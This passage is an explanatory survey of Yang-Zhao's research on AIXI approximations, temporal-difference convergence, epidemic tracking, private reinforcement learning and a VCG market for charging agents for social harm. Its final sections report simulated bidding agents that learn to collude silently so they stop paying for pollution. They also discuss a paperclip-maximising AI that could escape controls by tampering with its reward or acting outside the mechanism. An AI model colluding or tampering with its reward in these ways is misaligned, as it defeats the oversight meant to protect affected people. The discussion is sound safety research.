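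The agent used up to ten models at a time. The researchers compared it with U-Tree and PARSS-DT, the decision-tree methods from the 2022 paper, and with HedgeAIXI, a version of the new agent in which each new model inherits the weight of the model it replaces. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

| Task | Predicates per model | Result for DynamicHedgeAIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 | Less stable than U-Tree, but reached optimal play in the end |
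| Taxi | 17 | Far ahead of both decision-tree methods, and improved much sooner than HedgeAIXI |
| Epidemic control | 20 | Far ahead of both decision-tree methods, and improved sooner than HedgeAIXI |

The comparison with HedgeAIXI is the most informative because the two agents differ only in the weight rule. Both had flat learning curves in Taxi and epidemic control until they received useful models, and DynamicHedgeAIXI then improved faster. The researchers also plotted the model weights from one epidemic run between steps 40,000 and 60,000. The weight settled quickly on the best model after each replacement, and a newly added model gained the highest weight twice.

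Yang-Zhao and his co-authors attribute the early instability in rock-paper-scissors to weight continually moving to new models. U-Tree needed only two predicates for this small game and soon found the right splits. The sampling rule probably contributed too, because it rounds the number of informative predicates down. A model with two predicates is not guaranteed an informative one until the share reaches 50 per cent, after 36,000 steps, and is guaranteed two only after 76,000.

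The schedule suited a rule that favours newcomers. New models became steadily better, so an agent that always trusted the latest one might also have done well, but the researchers did not include that baseline. They also did not test a run in which an operator supplies worse models over time. In the epidemic experiment, the published exploration rate starts at 0.9999 and is multiplied by 0.999999 at each step, which would leave 92 per cent of actions random after 80,000 steps. Either the learning curve includes a great deal of random behaviour, or the published value differs from the one used.

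The experiments also do not test whether new predicates can stop the 2022 agent from wasting vaccinations. The predicates in the 2024 epidemic task come from the same families as before, such as infection rates and recent actions, and none records who has had which dose.

### The burden on the expert

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter present their method as a basis for teams of humans and AI systems. The human expert notices what the agent's models are missing and writes it in an expressive logical language. The agent weights the new knowledge by tracking how well it predicts rewards, so the expert does not have to set the weight or restart the run. A wrong suggestion does little harm because its model soon loses weight.

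The authors acknowledge that this division of labour puts a "huge burden of learning" on the expert. To match the simulated operator in the epidemic task, a person would have to assemble 20 predicates every 4,000 steps and know which ones were informative. The simulated operator did not have to discover anything, because the researchers had already sorted the predicates.

To remedy this, they propose a partly automatic process that generates predicates for the expert. They suggest running the 2022 filter repeatedly on small batches of recent data to keep supplying new models. This would relieve the expert of sorting through candidates, but the filter can only choose among predicates that can be made from the building blocks someone has provided. If no building block counts vaccine doses, the filter cannot produce a predicate about them. Their longer-term suggestion is statistical predicate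 invention, in which a program learns new concepts from data. It is meant to address this harder problem. They did not test either idea in the paper.

### Later approximations of AIXI

In November 2024, Ng published a short note, *Approximating Solomonoff Induction*, prompted partly by the AAAI paper. Solomonoff induction is the predictive half of AIXI. Ng explains that Hedge with log loss and a learning rate of 1 is an exact Bayesian mixture, and that this rate is the best choice when the true environment is in the model class. If the true environment may be outside the class, he writes, the rate has to fall over time to avoid pathological behaviour. DynamicHedgeAIXI keeps the rate at 1 although it is meant to cope with wrong models, so a falling rate would be an obvious change to test.

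Ng also places Hedge in a wider family of algorithms that mix over sequences of experts. One of them, Fixed-Share, assumes that the best expert changes at a constant rate, so an expert that has fallen far behind can recover quickly. DynamicHedge helps only new models in this way. An old model that becomes accurate again, perhaps because an earlier phase of an epidemic has returned, has to regain its weight gradually, and the agent may have dropped it by then.

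The AAAI abstract calls DynamicHedgeAIXI the "richest direct approximation of AIXI known to date", much as the 2022 paper had described Φ-AIXI-CTW. The 2024 agent is richer because its predicates can change during a run, though it often contains fewer prediction trees than the earlier agent. A single mixture over 34 predicates, as in the first 2022 epidemic experiment, contains vastly more trees than ten mixtures over 20. *On ensemble techniques for AIXI approximation*, by Veness, Sunehag and Hutter, had already described several ways to merge existing environment models into a stronger one, so combining whole models was not new.

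The claim has needed a qualifier since January 2026, when Noah (2026), in *Open-source AIT Software*, announced InfoTheory, a library whose AIXI-style agent can use any of the library's predictors, or a mixture of them, as a model of the world. According to its documentation, the predictors include context trees, statistical language models and two kinds of neural network, and mixtures can contain other mixtures. This is a broader range of models than Yang-Zhao and his co-authors used. The documentation does not describe predicates in higher-order logic or a way to add models during a run, so DynamicHedgeAIXI remains distinctive in both respects. No published test compares the two agents.

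A broader range of models does not by itself earn more reward. In his second announcement, *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (2026), Noah compared his version of the 2009 agent with two older implementations. It was 70 to 140 times as fast as one and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as the other. Its reward was below both in 6 of 18 trials, above both in 5 and between them in 7. These trials used context trees, so they don't test whether the neural models help.

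Yang-Zhao's agents choose actions by modelling their environment and simulating possible futures. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that does neither. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. Kim and Lee proved that its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum if its class of predictors includes the true one. The 2024 bound depends on a similar condition.

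Kim and Lee also built a working version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with the 2009 agent on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simple form of poker and a 4-by-4 grid. Over eight seeds per task, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time. It spends far less time on each decision, so it could learn from 100,000 steps while the older agent ran for 10,000. The older agent can still reach optimal play with much more computation. AIQI lacks the environment model that makes an approximation direct, so it can't be the richest direct approximation. But its results raise the question of whether richer models are the best use of limited computing time.

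Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied how errors in an approximate model affect an agent that plans with it. A planner tends to seek out situations where its model is too optimistic, and these may be situations that the training data rarely covered. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Suwandi proved that the error in a plan's estimated value is at most

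$$\delta(c) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\,\eta}$$

Here η is the model's prediction error on its training data, in bits. The number *c* is a chosen limit on how much more often a situation occurs under the plan than in the training data, and δ(*c*) is the probability that the plan exceeds this limit. With an error of 0.01 bits and a limit of 10, the second term is about 0.19. Suwandi also showed that neither term can be removed in general.

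This result matters for DynamicHedgeAIXI because it trains each new model on the previous 4,000 steps, which contain only what the agent did under its older models. If the agent had rarely used quarantine, the new model would have little basis for predicting its effects, even if the model's predicates were exactly right. A better list of predicates removes one source of error, but the agent still has to try the actions that its earlier models led it to neglect.

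## Papers on convergence, epidemic tracking, privacy and social cost

Yang-Zhao's earliest known paper already addressed training data that miss important situations. In *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge*, Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed (2019) studied when a common family of learning methods can be trusted to find the right answer.

### Temporal-difference learning

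These methods estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most problems have too many states to estimate one by one, so the learner describes each state *s* by a few numbers φᵢ(*s*), called features, and takes a weighted sum of them as its estimate V̂(*s*). After a step from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, temporal-difference learning computes the error

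$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

and changes each weight in proportion to δ times the matching feature. The estimate for *s′* is itself a guess, so a mistake there can feed back into the weights.

In one example, each state is a number between 0 and 1, which is also its only feature. Every reward is zero, so the right weight is zero. The learner trains on states spread evenly over the range, and every step leads to the state 1. The average change in the weight *w* is proportional to *w*(γ/2 − 1/3), so if γ is above 2/3, the weight moves away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, it grows by about 1.2 per cent per update on average, or roughly 100,000-fold over 1,000 updates.

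The problem comes from state 1, which has the largest estimate but almost never appears as a starting point in training, so training doesn't correct that estimate. Hutter and colleagues generalized this into a condition they call "flat extrema", which requires every weighted sum of the features, except the one that is zero everywhere, to reach its highest and lowest values on regions that the agent visits with positive probability. A sloping line fails because it peaks at a single point. State aggregation, which sorts states into groups and gives each group one estimate, meets the condition because its highest and lowest estimates each cover a whole group. Splitting the states into two groups at 0.5 would fix the example above.

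According to the theorem, methods that solve a projected Bellman equation, a version of the consistency rule between successive values that the chosen features can satisfy, reliably reach the true values if and only if the features have flat extrema. Without that property, they can fail even when some choice of weights is exactly right, because different environments can look identical to the learner. Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook. In one environment, a state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In another, two states with identical features replace it, one always giving +1 and the other always giving −1. The learner receives the same stream of features and rewards in both, but with all weights at zero, the mean squared violation of the consistency rule is 0 in the first environment and 2/3 in the second. A method that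 tries to minimise this violation therefore cannot determine which weights to choose.

The condition is less severe in practice than "if and only if" suggests. The proof that other features fail relies on a discount factor close to 1, and in the example the sloping feature does no harm when the discount factor is below 2/3. Earlier researchers had proved that standard temporal-difference learning converges when it trains on the states its own policy visits, so the new result matters mainly for learning from states that a different policy visits. The result doesn't cover the usual case, in which no choice of weights is exactly right.

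### Tracking an epidemic person by person

Yang-Zhao next worked on estimating the hidden state of an epidemic. The 2022 agent had a particle filter for estimating who was infected, but its feature selection discarded every predicate that used the filter. *Belief Acquisition as Stochastic Filtering* (Chen, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022) sets out a filter for problems of this size. Yang-Zhao is the third of the paper's four authors, who first posted it as *Factored Conditional Filtering*.

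A particle filter weights simulated copies of the epidemic by how well they fit the test results. In a large population, small differences in fit multiply quickly. If one copy gives each of 200 test results a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.75, the first gets about 400,000 times the weight of the second. The number of copies needed to keep one from dominating grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

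Chen and colleagues split the population into small clusters, possibly with only one person in each, and run a separate filter for each cluster. The filter predicts a person's condition from the current estimates for their contacts, then corrects the prediction with that person's own test. Suppose each infectious contact transmits the disease with probability 0.2, and a healthy person has two contacts whose probabilities of being infectious are 0.5 and 0.3. The person's risk of infection is 1 − 0.9 × 0.94, or 15.4 per cent. If tests are wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction, a positive result raises the risk to 62 per cent.

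Splitting introduces error because the filter treats the clusters as independent. If the two contacts live together and are always infectious at the same time, with probability 0.5, the true risk is 18 per cent, but the filter computes 19 per cent. Larger clusters preserve more of these links but bring back the original problem.

The same method can estimate the disease's parameters, such as its transmission and recovery rates. A second particle filter holds many candidate sets of parameter values, each with its own estimate of who is infected. When a test result arrives, the filter weights each set by the probability of that result under those values. If a positive test had a probability of 0.11 under one set and 0.06 under another, a positive result nearly doubles the first set's weight relative to the second's. Small random changes to the values keep the filter from converging on one set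 too early.

Chen and colleagues report accurate tracking and parameter estimates on various large real contact networks, and describe the error from splitting as surprisingly small. The method needs observations for each cluster, a known contact network and fixed parameters, and it does not choose actions. One version represents beliefs as formulas instead of collections of simulated copies, which the researchers think could help people examine why an agent acted as it did.

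### Privacy and its cost

Person-by-person tracking depends on sensitive data. Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, asked how an agent could control an epidemic while protecting the people whose data it uses. Their standard is differential privacy. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one entry and any set of outputs Ω,

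$$P(M(D) \in \Omega) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in \Omega) + \delta$$

Here δ is a small allowance, unrelated to the learning error above. The privacy budget ε limits how much one entry can affect the probability of an output. Apart from δ, that probability can change by a factor of at most 1.65 when ε is 0.5 and at most 148 when ε is 5.

This guarantee protects less than a patient might expect, because differential privacy hides only whether a person's data were in the sample. Yang-Zhao and Ng describe a close-knit community with a very contagious flu, where either almost everyone or almost no one is ill. Even a noisy count of cases then reveals whether Alice, a member of the community, has the flu.

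At each step, a trusted curator samples people and calculates what share are susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The curator adds random noise to each share and moves the result to the nearest valid set of shares. The agent receives only these noisy shares and calculates its reward from them, so it can use any standard learning algorithm without modification. However, the curator still sees everyone's raw data.

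Yang-Zhao and Ng tested the method with a neural-network learner on three social networks, sampling about 90 per cent of the people at each step. The agent could quarantine 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the population, starting with the best-connected people. The total budget had to last for 500,000 steps, so a total of 5 left only about 0.0007 per step. Their formula gives the following average noise on each share, before the correction to valid shares:

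| People in the network | Noise with a total budget of 5 | Noise with a total budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 82,168 | 3.7 percentage points | 37 percentage points |
| 196,591 | 1.6 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| 1,134,890 | 0.3 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |

The results follow the same pattern. With privacy budgets of 5 or more, performance was close to that of the learner without privacy on all three networks. Performance fell with budgets below 1, most sharply on the smallest network, but on the largest it was still close to the non-private level at 0.5. The learner could therefore combine strong privacy with good performance only in a very large population.

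The paper's main theorem bounds the error that privacy adds to the agent's value estimates, and the bound shrinks as the sample and the privacy budget, ε, grow. But ε is the budget for a single step, and at 0.0007 per step, the part of the bound that depends only on ε has barely shrunk, so the theorem does little to explain the good results. It also does not prove that an algorithm will find a good policy in a limited time.

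The noise also gives people less reason to lie. Someone who fears a lockdown might lie about being infected, but one false report can barely change the noisy shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected gain from lying in a single step is at most that step's budget.

### Charging agents for harm

Honest reporting is also central to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025). Of Yang-Zhao's known papers, this one bears most directly on AI safety. In a 2018 review of the safety of artificial general intelligence, Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter had listed as an open problem how to measure the social harm that can result when several powerful agents share an environment. Ng and colleagues propose a partial answer, a market mechanism that puts a price on the harm.

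They use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from economics. Each agent *i* reports a value *vᵢ* for every possible joint action. The mechanism chooses the joint action *a\** with the highest total value and charges each agent

$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*)$$

The first term is the most the other agents could get if agent *i* were absent, and the second is what they get when it is present. The payment is therefore the loss that agent *i* causes them.

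If a factory gains 5 from running a noisy machine and its neighbour values quiet at 3, the machine runs and the factory pays 3. If the neighbour values quiet at 8, the machine stays off and the neighbour pays 5, the gain the factory loses. The mechanism charges whoever changes the outcome, even if most people would call that party the victim, and it keeps the money. Ng and colleagues point out a similar oddity in trade, where an owner has to pay to keep a good that a buyer wanted. Both of their remedies require the mechanism to subsidise the trade.

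Agents that plan ahead report as their value the reward they expect from now on minus the payments they expect to make later. In one of the paper's examples, a factory can make one perishable item in each of two steps. Two agents value an item at 100 and 80, and a third, who arrives a step late, values it at 60. The first two agents get the items, in either order. Each pays 60, because if either were absent, the third agent would have received the second item. Their net gains are 40 and 20.

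Ng and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting its true values if all the other agents do the same. The payment rule makes the agent's expected result equal to the total value for everyone, minus an amount that its report cannot change, so exaggerating could only move the choice away from the best total.

The proof assumes that every agent fully knows the environment and the mechanism, and that all agents calculate values in the same way. The paper shows what can happen when they calculate differently, using a treasure that one agent values at 100 and another at 90. If the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and the second ignores future payments, they report 10 and 90, so the second wins although it values the treasure less.

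Real agents would have to learn these values. Ng and colleagues therefore adapt DynamicHedgeAIXI to predict payments as well as rewards and to submit its value estimates to the mechanism, which chooses the action. They acknowledge earlier findings that it is harder to get agents to report their values truthfully while they are still learning them.

### A simulated market for pollution permits

The paper's simulated market has two oil refineries, each of which earns $0.20 per litre and can produce 100 million litres a day. Refinery 2 emits twice as much greenhouse gas as Refinery 1 for the same output. With no charge for pollution, both run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. A fixed charge of $190 per ton would cut this to about 28,000 tons, but a regulator would first have to work out the right charge.

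The alternative is to cap emissions at 15,000 tons and auction the permits in five blocks of 3,000. The highest bidder wins each block and pays the other's bid, which is the VCG rule for a single item. In the first version, each refinery bids the full profit it could make from the next block (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Block | Refinery 1 bids | Refinery 2 bids | Winner | Price | Winner's gain |
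|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.1 | Refinery 1 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.1 | Refinery 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Refinery 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Refinery 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Refinery 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The cleaner refinery wins more permits but earns less, $3.1 million against $5.3 million, because it pays so much for the first block. Ng and colleagues then replaced these fixed bids with two agents that used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method. The average price of a permit depended heavily on what the agents were trying to maximise:

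| Goal of each refinery | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Profit on the next block (fixed bids) | About $750 |
| Its own total profit | About $100 |
| The two refineries' joint profit | $0 |
| Its own profit minus its rival's | About $550 |

For comparison, a single VCG auction of the same five blocks with honest bids would charge about $240 per permit. The fixed bids were therefore too high, because they ignored later blocks. But even the agents that pursued only their own profit pushed the price to less than half of $240.

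The agents that shared profits learned to collude without communicating. Both bid zero for the first block, and a random draw decided the winner. The winner then let the other refinery take the second block, and they divided the rest in a fixed order. Refinery 1 ended up with 9,000 permits and Refinery 2 with 6,000, as with the fixed bids. The cap held and fuel output stayed the same, but the refineries no longer paid to pollute.

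Rivalry caused a different problem in one run, where Refinery 1 bought every permit and overpaid for the last three blocks because letting its rival profit would have hurt its score more. Total output was 62 million litres, compared with 97 million under the fixed bids.

The auction also leaves out the people harmed by the pollution, so a permit's price reflects only its value to the other refinery. Their interests can affect the outcome only through the cap, which someone outside the market has to set. This part of the simulation therefore does not measure social harm, even though measuring it was the open problem.

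An appendix describes another mechanism, in which agents pay each other and groups cannot gain by colluding. It requires a central authority that knows or can learn every agent's true values. The refinery simulations did not use this mechanism.

### Powerful agents outside the market

Ng and colleagues apply their argument to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that turns all available resources into paperclips. They expect each additional paperclip to bring the system less reward, while other agents value stopping it more and more. Eventually, stopping is worth more to those agents than another paperclip is to the system, and the mechanism halts production.

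This works only if the other agents' reported values can outweigh the system's. The payment rule does not limit how much an agent may value paperclips, so an agent with very large rewards could win every decision. Ng and colleagues accept that social controls would fail if a single superintelligent agent's welfare dominated everyone else's. The system must also be unable to tamper with its own reward, or the value of further paperclips might never fall.

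Differences in patience could have a similar effect. The paper presents its support for agents with different planning horizons as an advantage, but it also cites an impossibility theorem from the economist Paul Milgrom's article *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (2024). Under the theorem, if agents discount the future at different rates and the group always chooses efficiently, the most patient agent ends up dictating the outcome.

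Enforcement is the most serious limit. The mechanism has to choose every joint action and collect every payment. Ng and colleagues see no fundamental way to impose this on powerful agents except on platforms built for the purpose, and state that it would not work on agents "in the wild". They present the ideal market as a benchmark for designing more practical controls.
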